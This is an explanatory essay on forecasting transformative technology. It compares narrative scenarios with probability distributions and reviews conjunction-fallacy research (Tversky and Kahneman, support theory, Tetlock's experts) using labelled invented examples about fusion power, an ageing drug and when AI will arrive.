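# Probability Distributions and Narrative Scenarios in Forecasting Transformative Technology

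## What a scenario says and what a probability distribution says

Forecasting transformative technology means judging whether, when and how a new technology will change human life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters mainly express these judgements as scenarios or probability distributions. A scenario describes one possible course of events, usually in chronological order. A probability distribution assigns probabilities, adding up to 100%, to all the possible outcomes of a question. The two forms developed in different professions, and people used to one often distrust the other.

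### What counts as transformative, and why it is hard to forecast

Writing on artificial intelligence (AI) often makes comparisons with the Industrial Revolution. In 2016 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because the common phrase "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

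By that standard, electricity falls short. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, class it as a general purpose technology, one that spreads widely, has many uses and sets off changes in other fields. It altered daily life, but it did not on its own shift measures of health and wealth as the Industrial Revolution did. They propose three levels of transformation, and at every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the Industrial Revolution as a phase transition after which "the old parameters no longer hold".

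Mokyr's phrase describes the forecaster's problem rather well. Anyone who extrapolates from data assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respect, but history offers only two cases of change on this scale, and one mostly predates written records. Forecasters also get very little practice. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the track record of forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could mean almost anything. Few of the forecasters had stated their confidence as a number. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that did collect precise numbers, mostly asked about events one to six months away.

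*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is a rare exception. It scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move, and the scoring could not be finished until 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The result gives some hope for long-range forecasting, but the samples were small. To give forecasters a reasonable chance, the researchers had also picked slow-moving subjects with known causes, which are nearly the opposite of an industrial revolution.

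### One forecast, written twice

Take an invented forecast about fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining atomic nuclei as the sun does. Fusion alone might not amount to an industrial revolution, but it is easy to picture, and the two forms work the same way for bigger changes. Here is the forecast as a story:

> In 2034 a private company's pilot plant starts selling electricity to the grid. Two governments that depend on imported gas promise to buy the output of the next twenty plants at a fixed price. Because of that promise, banks lend to the builders, suppliers open magnet factories, and the cost of a plant halves within ten years. Poorer countries begin to order plants in the late 2040s. In 2052 fusion supplies 1% of the world's electricity.

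And here is the same forecaster's view as a distribution:

| Year in which fusion first supplies 1% of the world's electricity | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2045 or earlier | 10% |
| 2046–2055 | 30% |
| 2056–2065 | 15% |
| 2066–2085 | 20% |
| After 2085, or never | 25% |

A reader learns from the story why fusion spreads and in what order things happen, with the purchase guarantee coming first, then the loans, then the cheap magnets. A banker who reads it can object that no bank would lend against a promise that the next government might break. In the table, the banker can dispute only the numbers, and a second forecaster who expected a state-run programme with no private lending could have produced the same ones.

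The story leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Someone who was 90% sure of fusion by 2055 could have written the same paragraph as this forecaster, who gives it a 40% chance (the top two rows) and sees a one-in-four chance that fusion will arrive after 2085 or never. The story also leaves out the alternatives. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who did most to make scenarios a planning tool, acknowledged this in *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), writing that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do "little or nothing" for the rest. Kahn still thought scenarios were worthwhile, because an analyst who has to write out particulars runs into problems that are easy to avoid in the abstract.

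The story is the forecaster's mainline, the single course of events he or she considers most likely. It ends in 2052, within the ten-year period that has the most probability and contains the mode, the single most likely date. The median is the date that the event is equally likely to come before or after. Adding down the column gives 40% by the end of 2055 and 55% by the end of 2065, which puts the median at about 2062. A reader who mistook the story's date for the median would be about ten years too early. The median is later because new technology can arrive decades after the most likely date but only a limited time before it.

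Numbers can carry some of the story's causal content if the forecaster adds conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a pilot plant sells power by 2035. If one does, the chance of reaching the 1% mark by the end of 2055 is 70%; if none does, it is 20%. Weighting each figure by the chance of its condition gives back the table's total:

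0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

The gap between 70% and 20% shows that the pilot plant matters a great deal to this forecaster, but not why.

Writing down probabilities for several dates also exposes errors that a story would hide. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Some people add up the yearly figures and get 100%. Others average them and get 1%, which is the risk for a single year.

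### What the percentages mean

Fusion will reach 1% of the world's electricity in some particular year or never, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often it happens. The 30% in the table is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the forecaster expects something given what he or she knows. Someone with a 30% degree of belief would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Henry Kissinger wanted this kind of estimate in 1973 when, according to Lawfare, he asked for "estimates of the relevant betting odds" on foreign affairs.

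Two people can hold different degrees of belief about fusion without either making an arithmetic mistake, but their records over many questions can show whose probabilities are more reliable. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Political experts are often poorly calibrated. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) reports that in a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, events that experts had called completely certain happened only 80% of the time.

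Calibration is a limited test of a forecaster. Muehlhauser warns that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, but useless, by answering "50%" to every question about a fair coin. Measuring calibration also takes dozens of settled questions, and very few can be settled by a single industrial revolution. In practice, anyone who trusts a forecaster on transformative technology assumes that skill on shorter-term, easier questions carries over.

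### Where the two forms come from

Scenario planning began with planning for nuclear war. After 1945 the RAND Corporation, a research body that the US Air Force had set up, tried to work out a nuclear strategy by calculation. Scoblic and Tetlock describe its first model, which recommended sending a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers with no bombs on board to swamp Soviet air defences. Kahn, who worked there, turned to imagined wars as a substitute for the experience that nobody had. The word "scenario" came from the film trade. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat in *Defining scenario* (2018), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" didn't sound dignified enough. The oil company Shell started its own scenarios in the 1960s, and Pierre Wack became the planner most closely associated with them. By 1973 the team had asked managers to imagine an oil crisis, and one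 began that October. Shell's own account (2013) is that the exercise left its decision makers mentally prepared, but it includes no comparison with how the company would have done otherwise. Planners in this tradition usually write several scenarios as a set and ask that each be plausible. Spaniol and Rowland found both features in their review of more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word.

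The other tradition grew out of decision analysis, the practice of choosing between options by weighing how good or bad each possible result would be against how probable it is. This requires probabilities, and forecasting tournaments became a way to find out whose probabilities to trust. Tetlock's study of experts led the research arm of the US intelligence agencies to set up a tournament in which volunteers gave numerical answers to questions like whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year, and organisers compared the answers with events. Each question had to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it meant. In 2009, some writers on AI proposed that distributions should replace storytelling about the future of AI. Many scenario planners think the far future is too open for probabilities at all.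 Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, looked back on the replies to their proposal to combine scenarios and probabilities. Several commentators were sceptical for much the same reason.

### Prediction, illustration and test

People write scenarios for three purposes, which readers often confuse. A scenario can be a prediction, the author's best guess at what will happen. It can illustrate how one possibility might come about, which need not be the most likely one. Or it can describe conditions for an organisation to test its plans against.

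In February 2026 two American organisations published scenarios in which US unemployment reaches about 10%, and neither meant it as a prediction. The Federal Reserve (2026) wrote its scenario for its annual stress test, which estimates how much 32 large banks would lose in a severe global recession. In the scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%. The Fed states that its scenarios are not forecasts. They don't need to be for this purpose, because a recession too mild to strain a weak bank would make a poor test however probable it was. Shell similarly says that *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) are meant to stretch managers to consider events that may be only remotely possible, and it tells investors not to rely on them.

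The other scenario, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), was an illustration. It is written as a memo from June 2028, with unemployment at 10.2% and share prices 38% below their peak. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and struggling companies cut more staff to pay for more AI. Citrini uses a worked example to answer the objection that falling sales would stop companies from spending on AI. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have dropped from $105 million to $90 million. The right way to read an illustration like this is to consider whether real companies would behave that way, which doesn't require a view about June 2028.

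Citrini had labelled the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". On the following Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* attributed the drop to the memo and to existing worries about new AI tools. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the dip "may have been" the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners despite notices that it was drama. But even an investor who didn't take the memo for a prediction had a reason to sell a little if they had never considered such a crisis and now gave it a 2% chance.

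Scenarios meant as predictions are rarer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* as a best guess at what would happen, but he told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that the chance of events following it literally is "extremely small". Even an author who sincerely means a story as a prediction therefore needs to indicate which parts they would stand behind. Writers can be as unsure as readers about what a scenario is for. Kokotajlo recalls an earlier workshop on AI futures where some participants produced timelines with dated events and others wrote short stories about a day in someone's life. Kahn insisted that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device", yet *The Year 2000*, the book that essay comes from, also contained technology forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) checked them almost half a century later in *Evaluation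 of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

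## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

A story as detailed as *AI 2027* has almost no chance of coming true word for word, as Kokotajlo admits. The same is true of every detailed story, good or bad, because adding a detail can never make the whole story more probable. Yet in experiments since the 1970s, people have often rated an outcome as more probable when it came with a cause or a fitting detail.

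### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is the joint occurrence of two or more events, such as "a pilot plant sells power and fusion reaches 1% of the world's electricity". The conjunction rule states that it can never be more probable than any one of the events in it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The rule holds because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens. The fusion forecast can be pictured as 100 equally likely futures, in 40 of which fusion reaches the 1% mark by the end of 2055. Suppose a private company builds the first working plant in 24 of those 40. Governments promise to buy the output of early plants in 12 of the 24, and in one of the 12 fusion reaches the mark in 2052. A story with all these details comes true in one future out of 100, while the plain outcome happens in 40. Adding a detail can never increase the count. At best, the detail follows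 from what the story already contains and leaves the count unchanged.

Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, even if one helps to cause the other. In the fusion forecast, the chance of reaching the mark by 2055 was 70% if a pilot plant sold power by 2035. But the chance of both events happening was only 28%, because the pilot plant was itself uncertain. A reader who imagines the plant already running is likely to have a figure closer to 70% in mind.

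### Forecasters who broke the rule

Professional forecasters might seem the people least likely to make this mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, which was then under martial law. The average answer was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with the invasion. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

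The forecasters thus rated a break that followed one particular crisis as more than three times as probable as a break for any reason. Each group saw only one of the two statements, so the first group could not have taken its question to mean "a break without an invasion", as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, notes in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. The inconsistency may be larger than threefold. Anyone who thought that half of all breaks would involve Poland, and who gave that half 0.47%, should have given a break for any reason 0.94%, almost seven times the first group's answer.

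Two other questions had the same design. Forecasters in Istanbul answered one about oil, and that April, 245 Canadian students had answered one about a flood.

| Outcome in 1983 | Judged alone | Added detail | Judged with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
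| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |

The gap is fairly small for oil. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people who read about a large drop in consumption think of higher prices without prompting, so mentioning them adds little. If so, a detail inflates a forecast most when readers would not have thought of it themselves.

Some caution is needed with the decimals because participants had to choose from nine values, ranging from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". Tversky and Kahneman also designed their questions to bring out the error, and they warn that the results do not show how common the error is in ordinary judgement.

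### What a supplied cause does

The most famous of these problems, which involves no cause, describes Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who is single, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how well something matches a mental picture. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule that a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts.

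Medical training did not prevent this error. Physicians who ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood placed an unlikely symptom below the same symptom paired with a typical one, on average 91% of the time.

A scenario usually persuades by linking causes to effects, and Tversky and Kahneman studied the influence of such links separately. They told 115 students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the longer statement. For another 90 students, the longer statement combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., and errors fell to 29%. A randomly chosen man is as likely to be over 55 whether his name is F. or G., so the difference probably came from the link between age and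 heart attacks. That link can't explain why 29% still erred.

Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. In another problem, students read about a Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. 23% of students ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop them from talking to the police. The longer statement can't be more likely, because it excludes other motives such as revenge or self-defence. From several problems like this one, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing that comes to mind. Good scenario writers look for causes with these qualities.

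Part of the effect comes from how easily people can imagine or recall an example, which psychologists call availability. In one minute, students could list an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. Other students guessed how many of each they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median guesses were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter. The ending makes words easier to recall, much as a cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people have little else to go on when they judge a one-off event. Richards Heuer, who wrote about judgement for intelligence analysts, describes in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* how people assess an event that seems unique by constructing stories that lead from the present to the event and judging how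 plausible those stories are. A published scenario gives readers such a story, so they don't have to construct one themselves.

People might also be answering a different question. When asked how likely an invasion followed by a break in relations is, they might estimate how likely the break would be if the invasion had happened. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with the heart-attack problem. They asked one group what percentage of men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, and those who broke the rule gave an average of 45%. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59%. If people had simply swapped one question for the other, the averages should have matched. Tversky and Kahneman believed that the conditional probability works as an anchor, a figure that pulls the estimate towards itself without replacing it.

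### Possibilities left inside "other"

Naming a cause also leads people to assign less probability to causes that nobody has named. The best evidence is a 1978 experiment on fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who ran the experiment, describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They asked students to think of 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the 100 among the causes on a diagram. One group's diagram named six causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and included a category for "all other problems". Other groups' diagrams named only three of the six and included the same category.

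Students who saw the full diagram of reasons a car might fail to start attributed 7.8% of failures to "other", and 46.8% to "other" and three of the named causes combined. Students whose diagram left out those three causes should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "other". Their figure for "other" was only double the original 7.8%, and most of the missing share went to the three causes still shown. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. The instructions had said that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

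Professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, did almost as badly as the students. However, a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, though even they did not correct fully for what was missing. The original paper, *Fault Trees*, also reported that a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. A single scenario is like a diagram with one branch. The fusion story has a private company, a purchase guarantee and cheap magnets, and every other way to reach or miss 1% of the world's electricity falls under "other".

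Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put these findings into a formula. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true and its alternative B is not is then

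P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, which means listing the particular things it covers, tends to increase its support. Suppose a reader gives "fusion reaches 1% by 2055" a support of 4 and "it does not" a support of 6, so the reader's probability for the first is 4/10, or 40%. Restating the first description as "fusion reaches 1% by 2055 through private companies, through a state programme or in some other way" raises its support to 6 and its probability to 6/12, or 50%. If a sceptic had instead listed ways for fusion to fail, raising the support for failure from 6 to 10, the probability would have been 4/14, or 29%. In either case, the reader has learned nothing about fusion unless one of the listed possibilities was new to them.

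The theory is also consistent with the Istanbul result. "A break in relations" includes a break over Poland, but the theory allows a general description to have less support than a vivid description of one case it covers.

Tversky and Koehler tried to rule out the possibility that people take a list as a hint, for example by assuming that private companies matter because the question mentions them. They let chance pick the item by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

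If one story gets too much weight because the others are missing, an obvious remedy is to write out the others. Philip Tetlock tried this in the study of political experts that became the book *Expert Political Judgment*, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered many sub-scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bad feeling, and the probabilities they gave these added up to 158% on average.

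The experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, were affected most, with totals averaging 209%. In the rest of the study, they had forecast better than hedgehogs, the experts who apply one big idea to everything. Their openness to other possibilities usually helped them, but it seems to have hurt them here because they could find every branch somewhat plausible.

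Scaling the numbers back to 100% is easy. With a total of 209%, a branch rated at 30% becomes 14%. But the foxes' scaled-down forecasts were less accurate than their original simple ones, and no better than the hedgehogs'. This is probably because they had overrated some branches much more than others, and dividing everything by the same number doesn't correct that. So a forecaster who adds more stories to balance the first may end up with a less accurate forecast than one who adds none.

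### Where a story hides its gaps

The experiments used additions of a few words. A full scenario contains dozens of such additions, and its form gives the writer places to pass over a difficulty without noticing. Here is an invented passage about a drug that slows ageing:

> In 2031 a monthly injection slows ageing in dogs by a fifth. Because the result is striking, regulators let the makers test the drug on people by tracking a blood marker of ageing, which saves decades of waiting. It works in people too. Health services, worried about the cost of pensions, offer it free to everyone over 50, and by 2050 most people work until they are 80.

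It reads smoothly enough, but there is a gap in every sentence.

| Wording | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|
| "In 2031 … by a fifth" | Why the effect is this large. With a twentieth in place of a fifth, regulators would have little reason to hurry, and the story would stop at its second sentence. |
| "Because the result is so striking, regulators let the makers test it…" | How likely regulators are to agree. They would also have a reason to refuse, since a blood marker may not predict how long people live. |
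| "The drug works in people too" | Almost everything. The whole story depends on this step, and the writer gives it six words and no reason. |
| "worried about the cost of pensions" | Whether the motive fits the act. Longer lives would make pensions more expensive unless people also retired later. |
| "by 2050 most people work until they are 80" | Who raised the pension age, and how they survived the next election. |

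The writer had to choose a single figure for the effect in dogs, because characters in a story cannot react to "somewhere between nothing and 30%". The rest of the story depends on that figure, so if the forecaster thought a fifth was near the top of the plausible range, the story describes only lucky futures from then on, and readers cannot tell this from the text.

Words like "because" and "so" cause a different problem. They usefully explain why a step might happen, but someone can have a good reason to act and still do so only one time in five. The passage moves from the dogs to the regulators to the patients in the same tone, although most people who know about drug trials would find the third step much more doubtful than the second.

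The pensions clause sounds sensible because ageing, health services and pensions are related subjects. It reads smoothly, so readers have no reason to go back and notice that the motive points the wrong way. Tversky and Kahneman describe a lawyer who makes a case more coherent by guessing at unknown facts, such as the motive, although each guess can only lower the case's probability. They think this effect helps explain both the appeal of scenarios and the "illusory insight" that scenarios often provide. The energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith have made the same complaint about scenarios in their field. The experiments did not compare good prose with bad, so the claim that readers treat style itself as evidence is an extrapolation from the findings about causes and motives.

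Thinking in stories also biases forecasts towards success. The ageing drug succeeds along one path, with each step following from the last, but it could fail in many unrelated ways, each of them unlikely. Suppose there are ten possible mishaps, such as a rare side effect, a patent dispute or a contaminated batch, and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping the drug. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, yet a story about any one of them would seem far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman point out that judging by scenarios therefore favours a plan's success over its failure, even when the two are equally probable.

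Some assumptions also underlie the whole story. According to Collins, Tetlock found that experts almost always worked out their odds as if their own understanding of the world were correct. A scenario writer who believes that ageing has one main cause will write a story in which one drug can slow it, and will probably never state the belief.

In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky advises readers to treat every detail as a burden on the forecast and to ask of each one separately, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a futurist who describes a slide into war with nanotechnology, in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. Any evidence the futurist has that such a war could happen is not evidence about which country would start it, but readers of a story easily take support for one claim as support for the claims around it.

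Yudkowsky also suggests that the Istanbul forecasters should have cut their estimates by a factor of at least four on seeing the word "and". That seems too strong as a general rule. It comes from the question with the widest gap, and estimates for the longer versions of the oil and flood questions were only about 1.6 and 1.4 times those for the shorter versions. The question about each detail is more useful than a fixed discount.

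One reader objected beneath the essay that detailed scenarios usually mean "something like this will happen" rather than "exactly this will happen", and that specific examples help people who have trouble with abstractions. This is a fair defence of many scenarios. If any large country could take China's place in the scenario, naming China doesn't make the forecast less likely. But "something like this" has no definite probability until the writer explains what would count. In the ageing story, readers might disagree about whether a drug that adds two healthy years but leaves pensions unchanged would fulfil the forecast.

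### Did the participants really make a mistake?

The Istanbul result has a more charitable reading. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only the break in relations did not think of Poland, and the second group, who were reminded of it, gave the better answer. As a commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, we cannot tell which of two estimates is wrong just because they are inconsistent. On this reading, the story showed forecasters a route they would otherwise have missed, and people who learn of a new route to an outcome should usually think the outcome more likely.

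But if a story gives readers good reason to raise its probability, they should raise the probability of the outcome too. Someone who gives an invasion and a break together a 0.47% chance should give a break for any reason at least 0.47%, and more if it could come about in any other way. A careful reader of a scenario can first raise the probability of the outcome if the story contains something new, and then give the story itself a lower probability. The charitable reading also doesn't explain the experiments where the same people saw both statements. In the heart-attack problem, 58% chose the longer statement with the shorter one right beside it.

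Other critics suspect that participants misunderstood the question. People asked to choose between "bank teller" and "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman checked this with their physicians, and 60 of 62 said they had not read the symptoms that way. People may also take "probable" to mean something like "informative", because detail makes a statement more useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though it is less likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a preference for informative statements may make the error more likely, but they also found the error in a game that did not use the word "probability". Participants imagined 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and bet on a sequence of colours. Red-green-red-red-red is a better bet than green-red-green-red-red-red,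 because the second sequence contains the first. Of the 125 students who played for a real $25, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which looks more typical of the die because it has a larger share of green.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the most sustained criticism. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the exchange through its angriest stage, in 1996. Gigerenzer doubted that probability theory applies to single events, and if it does not, an answer about one woman, Linda, cannot violate it. He also held that the error largely disappears when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists.

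Tversky and Kahneman had found this effect in 1983. When they asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when students also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the combination. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that counting people makes it easy to see that one group is part of another.

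That help depends on seeing both groups. In a test that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1996, students imagined 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. Among those who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups of students made the two estimates, the numbers for feminist bank tellers were significantly higher. Gigerenzer replied that no individual had been inconsistent. Kahneman and Tversky answered that, by the same logic, a trial could not show that one drug works better than another unless each patient took both. Collins sides with them, and their point matters more for forecasting, because someone reading a published scenario is like the students who estimated only the feminist bank tellers, with no plain version to compare with the detailed one. Readers can still use Gigerenzer's wording and ask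 in how many of 100 futures the outcome happens, and in how many of those it happens as the scenario describes.

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, then offered another explanation of the 1996 result. He argued that "and" does not always mean "both", since people who invite "friends and colleagues" to a party do not mean only the friends they work with. If some students had counted all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, they were right to give a larger number. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed the clumsier but clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the error would disappear, while Kahneman expected it to persist.

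Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, ran three experiments in which each participant saw only one version of the question about Linda. In the first and third experiments, but not the second, participants also made estimates about other groups, such as high school teachers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people and, as in the second experiment, left out the other groups. The table gives the average answers.

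| Of 100 people like Linda, how many are… | 2001, one other group | 2001, no other groups | 2001, five other groups | 2021, no other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The 2001 results partly supported each side. Frequency wording alone did not remove the error, and in two of the three experiments the clearer phrase made no difference. In the second experiment, though, people gave almost the same number for "bank tellers and are feminists" as for "bank tellers", as Hertwig had predicted. Kahneman called this "a complete surprise" and suggested that people read a phrase more analytically when they have nothing to compare it with. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, but noted that the other groups on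 the list had changed the answers, so a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing which groups to list.

The 2021 results weaken Hertwig's case because they come from the same conditions as the experiment that had supported it. "Bank tellers and are feminists" scored about twice as high as "bank tellers", and the results did not differ between the two phrasings. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a second problem from 2001, about a bohemian dropout called James, for which two of the original three experiments had found the error. In the replication, people gave 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, so adding a detail that suited James did not raise the estimate. Nobody has a settled explanation for why Linda's details mislead people and James's do not.

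## How to divide probability among several outcomes

The forecasters Tetlock calls foxes gave probabilities that added up to 209% because they judged each possible future for Canada separately. Dividing a fixed 100% among the outcomes prevents this, since giving more to one leaves less for the others. But someone has to choose the list of outcomes, and that choice affects the probabilities people give.

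The following example of the procedure uses made-up numbers. At the end of 2026, a forecaster is estimating when AI will be able to do any job that a person can do entirely at a computer.

### Defining the event and listing the outcomes

The forecaster first needs a definition that passes the clairvoyance test. "AI can do any computer job" fails because it doesn't say how well or at what price. A better version is "a business can buy an AI system that does any job a person can do entirely at a computer, at least as well as a typical professional and for no more than the professional's pay". The forecaster names five labour economists in advance to decide when this has happened. The wording affects the date. "Can buy" excludes a system that a laboratory keeps for itself, and "any job" means that a single occupation AI can't yet do could delay the date by years.

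Survey designers face the same task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI as capable as humans. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey fixed the professionals' standard at its 2025 level because the standard would otherwise keep rising as people used AI to get better at their jobs.

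The next step is to list the outcomes. This list, called a partition, must have no overlaps and no gaps. Overlaps are usually slips, such as listing both "2027–2030" and "2030–2035", which counts 2030 twice. Gaps are harder to notice. In 2025 the same institute offered its panel a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". A panellist who expected progress even slower than "slow" could not assign any probability to that outcome.

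A second problem was that the question asked panellists to predict which scenario the panel would later choose. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 25% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism of this framing, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

A catch-all outcome covers whatever the other outcomes leave out. In the example, that includes arrival after 2100, no arrival, and the chance that the question stops making sense, perhaps because the economists can't agree or because jobs have changed too much for the definition to apply. Assigning the catch-all a probability before the other outcomes helps. The students who judged why a car would not start gave "all other problems" far too little probability when they were shown a list of specific causes.

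### Starting from past cases

A forecaster needs a source of initial probabilities other than a story. The usual source is a reference class, a group of similar past cases with known outcomes. For a new capability, the choice of cases is never obvious. One crude option is to count every year since 1956, when the field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, as a failed attempt to develop it. That gives 70 failures by the end of 2026.

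The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after a run like this, for someone who began with no idea of the success rate. After n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts is

k / (n + k + 1)

For 2027 and 2028 together, this is 2/73, or about 3%. The table compares the shares from Laplace's rule with the forecaster's final shares.

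| Arrival of the capability | Laplace's rule | Final forecast | Final forecast, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 3% | 20% | 10% |
| 2029–32 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 2033–45 | 13% | 25% | 1.9% |
| 2046–2100 | 30% | 15% | 0.3% |
| After 2100, never or ill-defined | 49% | 10% | – |

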